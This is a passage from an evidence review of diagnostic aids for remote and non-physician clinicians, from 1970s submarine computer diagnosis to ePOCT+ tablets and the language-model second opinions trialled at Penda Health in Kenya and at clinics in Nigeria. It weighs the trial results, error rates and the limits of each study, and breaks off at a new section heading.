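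Feedback is harder to provide to a remote nurse, who has no project assistant. Several of the English hospitals had one who followed up patients and told the doctors what had happened to them. These assistants also ran the computer for about 30% of the patients for whom doctors were supposed to consult it, while the doctors ran it themselves for 44.5%.

Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992), in *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, studied 5,193 patients from one hospital and found that most of the benefit came from doctors recognising non-specific pain early and correctly. This should matter even more at an isolated post, where the alternative to reassuring a patient may be flying them out.

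### Aboard a submarine

The US Navy was already interested in computer-assisted diagnosis because its nuclear submarines carried no doctor. A hospital corpsman, a senior enlisted paramedic, looked after the crew. Henderson, Ryack and colleagues (1978), in *Adaptation Of A Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program For Use By Hospital Corpsmen*, write that acute illness on patrol put the patient at risk and could lead to an expensive evacuation or the loss of the mission. The corpsman had no X-ray machine, and he could ask for advice by radio only in an emergency and if the mission allowed it. Abdominal pain was the most common complaint among crew members evacuated from submarines for medical reasons.

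Evacuation could kill a patient, because a helicopter had to lift him off the submarine, but he could also die aboard if his appendix burst. The program's diagnosis was therefore useful mainly for deciding which risk to take.

Ryack, Henderson and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines*, first tried the program on land. Trainee corpsmen with about eight hours of instruction examined patients in the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego, and the program worked from their notes. It correctly diagnosed 61.6% of the 133 patients, compared with 73.7% for the emergency room doctors.

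The researchers also worked out what would have happened if the patients had been at sea and someone had acted on each diagnosis.

| | Acting on the program | Acting on the doctors' diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 76.7% | 89.1% |
| Evacuated without need | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| Kept aboard when he needed evacuation | 5.3% | 0.6% |

The last row is the most worrying, with about seven of the 133 patients for the program and one for the doctors. Ryack and colleagues nevertheless found the program's performance on diseases that need evacuation encouraging. They thought its false alarms were unlikely to cause needless evacuations at sea, because a corpsman would normally watch a patient for a while before asking for a helicopter, and the right diagnosis would become clearer in that time. But the false alarms concerned them, and they were looking for ways to correct the problem.

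They suggested two main reasons for the gap between San Diego and Leeds. The Leeds frequencies came mostly from patients of all ages whom a doctor had already examined and referred, while the San Diego patients were aged 14 to 60 and had not yet seen a clinician. The trainees also had little clinical experience, so they probably missed or misrecorded some findings. A lone health worker using a similar tool today would face both problems.

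In a second study, at a naval clinic in Virginia, trainee corpsmen working without the program diagnosed 83.3% of 42 patients correctly, a higher rate than either the program or the doctors achieved in San Diego. But most of the Virginia patients had non-specific pain, and a trainee who gave everyone that diagnosis would also have been right 83% of the time. The trainees recognised only 28.6% of the more specific diseases, such as appendicitis, which works out at two patients out of seven, while the program had recognised 61.3% in San Diego. The numbers are small and the patients were different, but the results show why overall accuracy is a poor measure when most patients have nothing serious.

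The Navy began trials at sea in July 1982. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Osborne, 1983) reports on the first 15 months. Corpsmen on 51 submarines had the program and a datasheet much like the one used in English hospitals, while those on another 52 had only the datasheet. Together they reported 30 cases. When researchers checked the submarines' medical logs, they found that corpsmen had not reported 80% to 90% of cases, mostly because of the paperwork and worries about how the Navy would use the data.

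Osborne lists 26 of the cases in full. By a count of his list, the corpsman's first diagnosis matched the final one 19 times, and so did the program's. This overstates the accuracy of both, because when a man recovered aboard, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the corpsman's own records. For the eight men the Navy evacuated, they could use hospital data, and in those cases the corpsman was right three times and the program four. Four of the eight turned out to have non-specific pain, which by the project's own definition doesn't require evacuation.

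The program's probabilities were also far too high. It gave its top diagnosis a probability above 95% in 23 of the 26 cases, but that diagnosis was right in only 17 of those 23, or 74%. A corpsman who took the probabilities literally would have expected about one mistake, but there were six. Several of the mistakes were unavoidable, because four of the men had diseases that weren't on the program's list.

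One of those four was vomiting blood. The program returned non-specific pain, and the corpsman agreed that the belly seemed harmless, but he asked for an evacuation because he knew that vomiting blood is serious. The man had a bleeding ulcer and needed several units of blood ashore. This case is a good example of why the decision should stay with the person at the bedside, though a less experienced corpsman might have taken the program's answer as permission to wait.

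Everyone who used the datasheet found it helpful, with or without the program. One corpsman copied the datasheet's terms into a radio message to shore. The message was complete and easy to follow, and the squadron's medical officer recommended an evacuation. So a form can also make specialist backup more useful on the rare occasions when it is available, since a distant doctor can only advise on what the medic reports.

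Osborne expected that, at this rate of reporting, the planned five-year trial would collect only 10% to 20% of the data it needed. Lone clinicians have little time for research paperwork, which is one reason good evidence from places like submarines is scarce.

### A decision tree for sick children

The second method is a decision tree. Each answer determines the next question, and each branch ends in an instruction, such as "refer now" or "no antibiotic", rather than a probability. Paper versions of the WHO's childhood guidelines work this way, but health workers often skip steps. A phone or tablet version can present the steps in order.

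ePOCT+ is one of the best-studied of these tools. It runs on a tablet and covers children up to the age of 14. Its main purpose is to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, which breed resistant bacteria. A nurse who can't tell a viral infection from a bacterial one has good reason to prescribe an antibiotic just in case, since the harm from one needless course is small and the harm from missing pneumonia may be fatal.

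For a two-year-old with a fever and a cough, the nurse enters the child's age and symptoms on the tablet, then answers questions about signs of severe illness, such as convulsions or being unable to drink. The nurse then enters measurements, such as the breathing rate, and does bedside tests that give results within minutes. A finger clip measures oxygen in the blood, and a drop of blood shows whether the child is anaemic. Another drop is used to measure C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation and tends to rise more in bacterial infections than in viral ones. The tablet then recommends a treatment. For instance, a low CRP in a child who is breathing normally supports sending the child home without an antibiotic.

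*A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports a trial of the tool's predecessor, e-POCT, at nine clinics in Dar es Salaam. Every child assessed with e-POCT had a malaria test and the oxygen and anaemia measurements, but only some needed a test for CRP, blood sugar or a further marker of infection. Limiting these tests saves money and supplies, which are both short at a remote clinic.

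The main trial of ePOCT+ randomised health facilities in Tanzania and included 44,306 sick children. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports that children at facilities with the tool were about a third as likely to get an antibiotic as children at the other facilities. Clinical failure (roughly, a child not recovering as expected) was no more common. This is much stronger evidence than anything from the submarines or the English hospitals, because the trial was large, randomised and measured patient outcomes.

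The trial can't rule out rare harms. Suppose one child in 10,000 has a dangerous infection that the tool would leave untreated. The trial would include only four or five such children, split between the two groups, which is too few for any statistical test to detect a difference.

As in the English trial, the researchers introduced several things at once: the tablets, the bedside tests, training and mentorship. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* summarises a smaller study that gives some idea of what changed in the consulting room. Observers sat in on 225 consultations at facilities with ePOCT+ and 225 at facilities without it. Health workers checked an average of 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs with the tool and 26% without it. They prescribed antibiotics in 37.3% of consultations with the tool and 76.4% without, and 81.9% of their antibiotic decisions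 were appropriate with it, against 51.4% without.

Even with a tablet prompting them and an observer in the room, health workers skipped more than half the checks. Either many of the checks don't affect the decision much, or the CRP test and the training account for much of the benefit. If the latter, the same tool without the tests might achieve much less. Similar tools in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda reduced prescribing by less, or not at all. The Tanzanian researchers think this is mainly because ePOCT+ covers more illnesses and includes tests such as CRP. That is plausible but untested, since the countries and the way they introduced the tools also differed.

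A later study in Rwanda could help to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the advice. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* describes 32 health centres, half of which used ePOCT+ from the start. For the first five months, the other half recorded their patients in the same app with the algorithm removed. Both groups therefore had a form to fill in, unlike in most earlier studies. The researchers divided the centres by geography, not at random, so local differences could still affect the comparison.

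The staff in these studies have training close to that of a nurse at a remote clinic, and the tests need little equipment. Supplies are a bigger obstacle, because if the CRP cartridges run out, the nurse loses part of the evidence that made it safe to withhold an antibiotic. Distance also matters, because a mother who has walked all day can't easily bring her child back the next morning if the fever gets worse. A nurse might reasonably treat that child at a lower level of suspicion than the tree allows.

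### Where fixed questions fall short

Rare diseases are a problem for both methods. De Dombal's program divides 100% probability among the diseases on its list, so a patient with some other disease still gets one of the listed diagnoses, often with a high probability. In the first Leeds trial, eight of the 304 patients had conditions that the program couldn't name, including bleeding ovarian cysts, as did four of 26 on the submarines. With a decision tree, a child with an unusual illness may pass every check and go home. Designers could add a branch for cases that don't fit, which advises observing the patient or calling someone, but they would have to work out how the tool could recognise such a case.

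Patients with several problems at once are also difficult. The abdominal program looks for one disease that explains all the findings. Childhood guidelines work better because they deal with cough, fever and diarrhoea separately, but for a malnourished child with all three, they may give the nurse a long list of treatments with no order of priority. Older patients with several long-term illnesses would be harder still.

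Entering data also takes time. In the English trial, doctors filled in forms for 77% of the patients who should have had one, and about 30% of the users who answered a survey said the system took too much time when they were busy. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that tried the system in 1987. A year later, only two still used it routinely. Computers are much faster now, but a busy nurse still has to ask the questions and type in the answers.

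Health workers override these tools for good reasons and bad ones. The corpsman who evacuated the man with the ulcer was right to ignore the program, while a nurse who prescribes an antibiotic because the parents expect one probably isn't. A supervisor who sees only that the health worker overrode the tool can't tell these cases apart. Asking the health worker for a short reason would help, but it would add even more typing.

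### New assistants for people out of contact

Newer systems try to keep the structure but loosen the limits on what the user can enter. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* (Chowhan, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a telemedicine centre in rural Rajasthan, India. A trained health worker sits with the patient and enters age, symptoms, blood pressure, heart rate and blood oxygen. The worker can describe the symptoms in their own words, and software matches misspelt or colloquial phrases to standard terms. The system then suggests a diagnosis and treatment to a doctor on a video call, who can change anything and must approve every prescription. After setup, the system can run offline, but the video call needs an internet connection.

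On records of 4,401 consultations, the system chose the same one of 21 broad disease categories as the doctor's final entry 87.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for a simple set of rules. But the doctor had seen the system's suggestion before making that entry, so if doctors sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion, it was counted as correct. The submarine trial had much the same flaw. Chowhan and colleagues say the system needs testing on outside data, and in practice, before anyone deploys it more widely.

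NASA and Google have developed an AI medical assistant for space crews and tested it on simulated cases. They had little alternative, because so few astronauts fall seriously ill in space that collecting enough real cases would take decades. Simulation also has advantages, because the testers know the correct answer, can include emergencies that nobody has yet had in orbit, and can run the same case again after changing the software.

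Written cases, though, leave out much of what went wrong for the corpsmen in San Diego, because the writer has already decided which findings matter and recorded them correctly. In a spacecraft, a crew member with limited medical training would have to examine a colleague in weightlessness, perhaps while frightened for him, and the assistant would depend on what she noticed. A better test would have her examine a volunteer acting as a patient, with the drugs actually on board and a long radio delay.

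A small number of simulations gives only limited evidence of safety. If an assistant handled 30 simulated emergencies without a dangerous mistake, its true rate of dangerous mistakes on such cases could still be as high as about 10%. That result would justify more testing, but not letting a crew rely on the assistant alone.

Krumsvik and Slettvoll (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and health empowerment in rural communities*, describe a real patient in Norway, a 16-year-old boy with a high fever, swollen tonsils and trouble swallowing. He lived in a city, where the first available GP appointment was five days away. The researchers retold his illness as if he lived in a mountain village cut off by an avalanche.

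The family consulted o3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They first described only a few symptoms, and o3 suggested bacterial tonsillitis but warned of a possible abscess beside the tonsil. Over the next two days they asked again with more detail. Their final question included his temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, a heart tracing and a CRP of 130 mg/L from a home analyser (normal is below 5). o3 still gave bacterial tonsillitis as the most likely diagnosis and recommended that someone examine him in person within 24 hours. A doctor the family knew examined him that evening and prescribed penicillin. Two days later the fever had gone and his CRP was down to 23.

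The model gave sensible advice and didn't encourage the family to manage without a doctor. But one case isn't enough to tell how often such advice is right. Many sore throats get better without antibiotics, so his recovery is weak evidence that the model helped. The family was also unusual because they owned a CRP analyser and a mobile heart monitor and had long experience of asking language models about health. They had no fixed form to follow, so they had to know for themselves which findings to report.

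The case is weaker evidence for remote care because the avalanche was imaginary. In a village that was really cut off, the doctor could have come that evening only if he already lived there, and somebody there would have needed a stock of penicillin. The family would also have needed a connection to reach o3, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Krumsvik and Slettvoll note that some sparsely populated districts depend on a single link that an avalanche can cut. Their research centre plans to try the chatbot in three municipalities that avalanches do isolate, which should be a much better test.

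## Does a language model's second opinion improve care by non-physician clinicians?

Fixed questions help only with the problems their writers foresaw, but a language model can comment on almost any patient. It could therefore give a second opinion to a nurse or clinical officer who has nobody to ask. Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. When a model checked their work, clinical officers there wrote better notes and plans. A randomised trial didn't show that their patients did better, though it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

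### How AI Consult works

Penda's clinics are open day and night and have laboratories and pharmacies on site. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to remind officers of the national guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered few conditions, and officers still made mistakes when taking histories and diagnosing other illnesses.

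In February 2024, Penda added a language model and called the new tool AI Consult. An officer who wanted advice clicked a button, and the model commented on the notes so far. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Officers mainly asked about difficult cases and often skipped the tool when the problem looked familiar. This is a weakness because an officer who feels sure that a child has a cold won't ask whether it could be pneumonia.

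Since January 2025, a new version has run automatically. Whenever the officer finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. It adds instructions that summarise the relevant guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

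A green tick means the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks an alert that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her plan. In one example from Korom and colleagues, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda first gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two halves over 11 weeks and nearly 40,000 visits. They recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to review the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The doctors scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

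The table shows the results for the last seven weeks, after an introductory month. The error rates are approximate, worked out from the published reductions.

| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
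| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Even when clinicians had the tool, the doctors found a treatment error in about half of the visits. Some of the doctors may have been strict, and they often disagreed. When two of them read the same notes, their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But because the doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreements more likely hid part of its effect than created a false one.

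A bigger problem is that the doctors saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote more, about 600 characters per visit by the end compared with 490. If an officer listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down, her notes look the same as those of an officer who never listened. A tool that prompts her to record it will raise her score without changing the child's care. This may partly explain why history-taking improved most, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem at two Nigerian clinics by having doctors examine the same patients.

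Coaching also seems to have mattered a great deal. In the introductory month, when officers had the tool and some training, their treatment errors were only 4% lower than in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. At the start, they left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who couldn't see the alerts. The rate fell to 20% after Penda made the tool faster, had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and told officers how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

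The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the effect of the tool and the coaching together. Coaching, like the feedback in the English trial of de Dombal's program, is hard to provide to a nurse who works alone, so she might gain less than Penda's officers did.

The officers may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits with a red first response from the model on any part of the record fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. If officers were avoiding mistakes before the model flagged them, the benefit could last through an internet outage. But they may also have learned which wording avoids a red response.

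The doctors still found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the model's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red, so a green response was only weak reassurance. Errors in tests did not clearly differ by colour, occurring in 31% of green visits, 33% of yellow and 29% of red, so an officer couldn't have relied on the colour to judge whether she had ordered the right tests.

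Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to quality. Patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

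Penda's safety reports describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen who died during the introductory month. The model had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and a check of the child's breathing, but red alerts weren't appearing reliably at the time, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and its staff helped to analyse the results.

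### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous test of patient outcomes, which began four days after that study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

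Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided whose treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which officers had the tool. Treatment failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

The researchers could analyse 9,347 of the patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Chance could explain either the slightly higher raw failure rate with the tool or the lower adjusted odds.

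Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more of its patients at those clinics will look worse.

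The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers for two clinics.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

In this example, the tool prevents a fifth of the failures at each clinic. It still looks worse overall because most patients in its group attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted result deserves more weight than the raw one because it mostly compares patients within the same clinic.

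The tool also did better in the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so the clinics look more alike than they would if analysed separately.

The trial was designed to detect a large benefit, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. At a failure rate of 2%, a group of about 4,650 patients would have only about 93 failures, and that number could easily vary by 20 in either direction by chance. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would mean preventing one failure in every 200 visits, which would be well worth having, but by the usual calculation a trial would need more than 30,000 patients to detect it reliably.

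Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, occurring in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The researchers estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. The independent reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the tool, but a trial of this size can't rule out rare harms.

Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. The researchers also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could discuss their cases. Penda had also offered the earlier version at all its clinics in 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had probably already learned from it.

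### Better plans, little change in treatment

The doctors on the panel also read the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. The trial team's summary, the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, bases its headline on ratings like these, although they weren't the trial's main outcome.

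If decisions had improved a lot, some of the improvement should have appeared in how officers managed the several conditions the researchers had chosen to check.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Of these, started treatment | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Patients with a fever of 38°C or more who got antibiotics | 79% | 76% |
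| Young children assessed for malnutrition who got that diagnosis | 36% | 38% |
| Patients judged at risk of diabetes | 54% | 50% |
| Of these, tested for diabetes | 5.8% | 5.1% |

The only statistically significant difference was in diabetes risk, which the officers with the tool identified in fewer people. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised that some of these patients already had diabetes. Few of the people at risk had a test in either group, so the tool didn't fix the lack of follow-up tests.

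Some of these comparisons involve too few patients to reveal much. Only 315 had a high fever, for example. The blood pressure result is more informative because it covers more than 5,500 adults, and the upper limit of its confidence interval is an 8% increase in the odds of a new diagnosis. Perhaps the officers and the model both focused on the complaint that had brought the patient in.

The model cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, which would more than cover that cost, but the comparison leaves out the record system, internet connection and staff training. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in each. In the earlier study, officers spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, so a clinic with long queues should still measure the effect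 on waiting times.

### How officers responded to red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2% (about one in 24).

The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if it objected every time an officer followed the advice fully, it must also have objected in at least 521 of the 805 cases where the officer followed it partly or not at all. So the officers seem not to have followed a lot of good advice, which could help explain why their patients did no better.

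But the panel could judge only from the written record. An officer may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test, or may have followed the alert's recommendation without recording it. Advice can also be safe and appropriate but make little difference, as with a reminder to record a temperature.

The review also covered only the alerts that the model raised. It can't show how often the model gave a green tick to a dangerous plan, which would be the harder mistake for a lone officer to notice. In the earlier study, doctors found treatment errors in a third of green visits, which suggests that such mistakes could be common, although many of those errors may have been minor.

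### Harmful advice from the earlier version

Some of the same researchers had already studied the version that officers used by clicking a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Each record showed the officer's notes before the advice, the advice, and the final notes.

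The doctors had safety concerns about the officers' original notes in 37% of the records, and in 9% they thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. In one case, an officer had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. The model flagged signs of anaemia in her blood results and suggested iron deficiency, and the officer added this to the notes.

The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but in 115 (7.8%) it also contained at least one recommendation that the doctors considered potentially harmful. Nearly half of these involved an unsuitable medicine. Officers adopted the harmful recommendation fully in 25 cases and partly in 42 (58% in total). They changed their notes after 38% of all the model's responses. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that officers weren't filtering out the bad advice.

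The doctors also judged that the model had reduced or removed a risk in 118 records, more than the 67 in which its harmful advice reached the final notes. These counts don't account for how serious each risk was. Follow-up reviews found no patient whom the harmful advice had injured.

The model's output contained a false statement in 50 records. It expanded "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinic at a higher altitude could get this false alarm more often, and might send healthy people on a long journey as a result.

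These results apply to the longest form of advice the tool offered. Obong’o and colleagues found that officers chose it for 15% of their requests and a one-paragraph summary for 61%. Shorter answers leave less room for both harmful suggestions and important warnings.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Community health workers have much less training than clinical officers, so they might gain more from a second opinion. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers from four Rwandan districts outside the capital to record questions about typical patients. The workers spoke in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and the researchers kept 5,609 of their questions.

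Rwandan GPs, senior nurses and five language models answered the questions. Expert reviewers then scored the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, such as whether an answer left out important information or suited local conditions. On questions in English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.53. The GPs scored 0.83 points lower than Gemini-2 on average. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study of written cases from Kenya, reports similar findings.

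The models scored only about 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda, except for a specialised medical model whose answers were unusable. That drop looks smaller than the one PATH cites for GPT-4o, though the two tests measured different things.

Part of the models' advantage came from the length of their answers. The GPs' score for avoiding irrelevant material was close to their best score on any criterion, but they scored only 3.38 for including everything important. The reviewers seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, but a health worker treating a sick child might prefer two sentences telling her what to do.

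The questions were also clearer than many that a model would receive in practice. The health workers had a day's training in how to describe a case fully and were told to record in a quiet place. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, for reasons such as missing information or inaudible speech, and people corrected the transcripts. A tool used in practice would also have to handle questions like the rejected ones, preferably by asking the health worker for the missing details.

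The models' answers cost less than half a US cent each, compared with $5.43 for a GP's and $3.80 for a nurse's. Having experts check the answers would cost far more than generating them. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, expert checks would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the study's reviewer pay rate. Nobody treated a patient based on these answers, so the study can't show whether the advice would have improved anyone's health.

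### From Nairobi to a remote clinic

Penda's officers have much the same training as staff at many remote clinics in Africa, but they work in a far better-equipped system. Penda already audited their notes and gave them feedback, which probably left fewer mistakes for the model to catch. A remote clinic without such checks could benefit more, but its staff might find the advice harder to follow, because a blood test that takes an hour at Penda could require a day's travel. Penda had to adjust the model's instructions to stop it from recommending tests that Penda's clinics didn't have. Another clinic would need to adapt the instructions to its own tests and medicines, and update them when supplies ran out.

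The tool also needs an internet connection and an electronic record that someone fills in during the visit. Some of Penda's officers were used to typing up their notes later, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. A clinic that keeps paper records would have to change how it works before it could use the tool.

GPT-4o is now old, and newer models probably give better advice. But if officers fully follow only a fifth of red alerts, even though the alerts are mostly sound, a better model may not help patients much unless officers act on more of its advice. The next trial should also be independent of the supplier. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop AI Consult, though it had no role in the design or analysis of the randomised trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

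Researchers have begun to look beyond private city clinics. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned observational study of whether models could help community health workers in Rwanda, including with referral decisions. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics, starting in Rwanda, according to the Borgen Project, a US anti-poverty group. A programme that large could include enough patients to detect a reduction of five failures per 1,000, if the clinics receive the tools in a random order and someone follows up the patients, including those without a phone.

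## Can a generalist tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice?

A clinician's ability to reject a language model's second opinion protects patients only if she rejects bad advice more often than good advice. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to a doctor's, and 34% of those that would have moved their plans further away. In experiments, deliberately wrong advice has also misled qualified doctors, including some who had studied how language models go wrong.

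### A doctor sees the same patients

Abaluck and colleagues ran the Nigerian study at two private clinics in the city of Kano. The 21 health workers in the study had a three-year diploma in community health. People with this diploma usually work under a nurse or doctor, but in rural and underserved areas they may be the main clinicians at a public clinic, so the participants' training is close to that of staff at many remote posts.

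The health workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, they took a history, did an examination and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines. Software sent these notes to a language model. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), the study's public registration, identifies the model as OpenAI's o1-mini. The health worker read the model's comments and could then revise the plan.

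Neither version affected the patient's care. A doctor at the clinic examined the patient from scratch and provided the treatment, then rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which one was revised. This was a more direct test than the reviews of notes at Penda. In the first weeks, a software fault always put the original plan first, so the researchers discarded the doctors' ratings from that period.

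The health workers liked the advice. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model after only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because each report required a written explanation. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 agreed that it had sometimes made errors.

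The doctors saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. For about half the patients, they expected the two plans to do equal harm, and when they had a preference, they favoured the revised plan only slightly more often. The revised plans left out a necessary medicine in about 36% of cases, down from 38%, but tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

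The most harmful plans fell from about 3% of the total to 2%. This could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it may be the study's most important result, because the benefit of preventing one disaster can outweigh the burden of many unnecessary tests.

### Which advice the health workers followed

The model recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient, despite instructions to be brief. The researchers used GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, to sort these recommendations. In its classification, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and 12% had an unclear effect. The health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations.

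They judged some kinds of advice better than others. The table shows how often they followed each kind, calculated from the study's published averages.

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed when it led closer to the doctor's plan | Followed when it led further away |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
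| All | 37% | 34% |

The health workers chose fairly well among recommendations about medicines, which they prescribe every day, but they could barely tell good recommendations about tests from bad ones. The model's recommendations were also worst for tests, where just over half led away from the doctor's plan.

Advice to ask the patient more questions or examine them further was helpful more often than any other kind. The health workers ignored most of it, possibly because following it meant starting the consultation again. The overall figures of 37% and 34% are so close partly because much of the good advice was of this kind, which the health workers seldom followed whether it was good or bad.

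For medicines and tests, the generalists' choices about which recommendations to follow brought them closer to the doctor's plan than following every recommendation would have. Per 100 patients, their choices about medicines produced about ten more changes towards the doctor's plan than away from it, while following every recommendation would have produced about six. Their choices about tests produced about four more changes away from the plan than towards it, but following every recommendation would have produced about twelve. They also passed over a lot of useful advice about histories and examinations.

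These counts give every change equal weight, and GPT-5 may have put some recommendations in the wrong group. They also depend on the doctor having been right.

### More tests but no more cases

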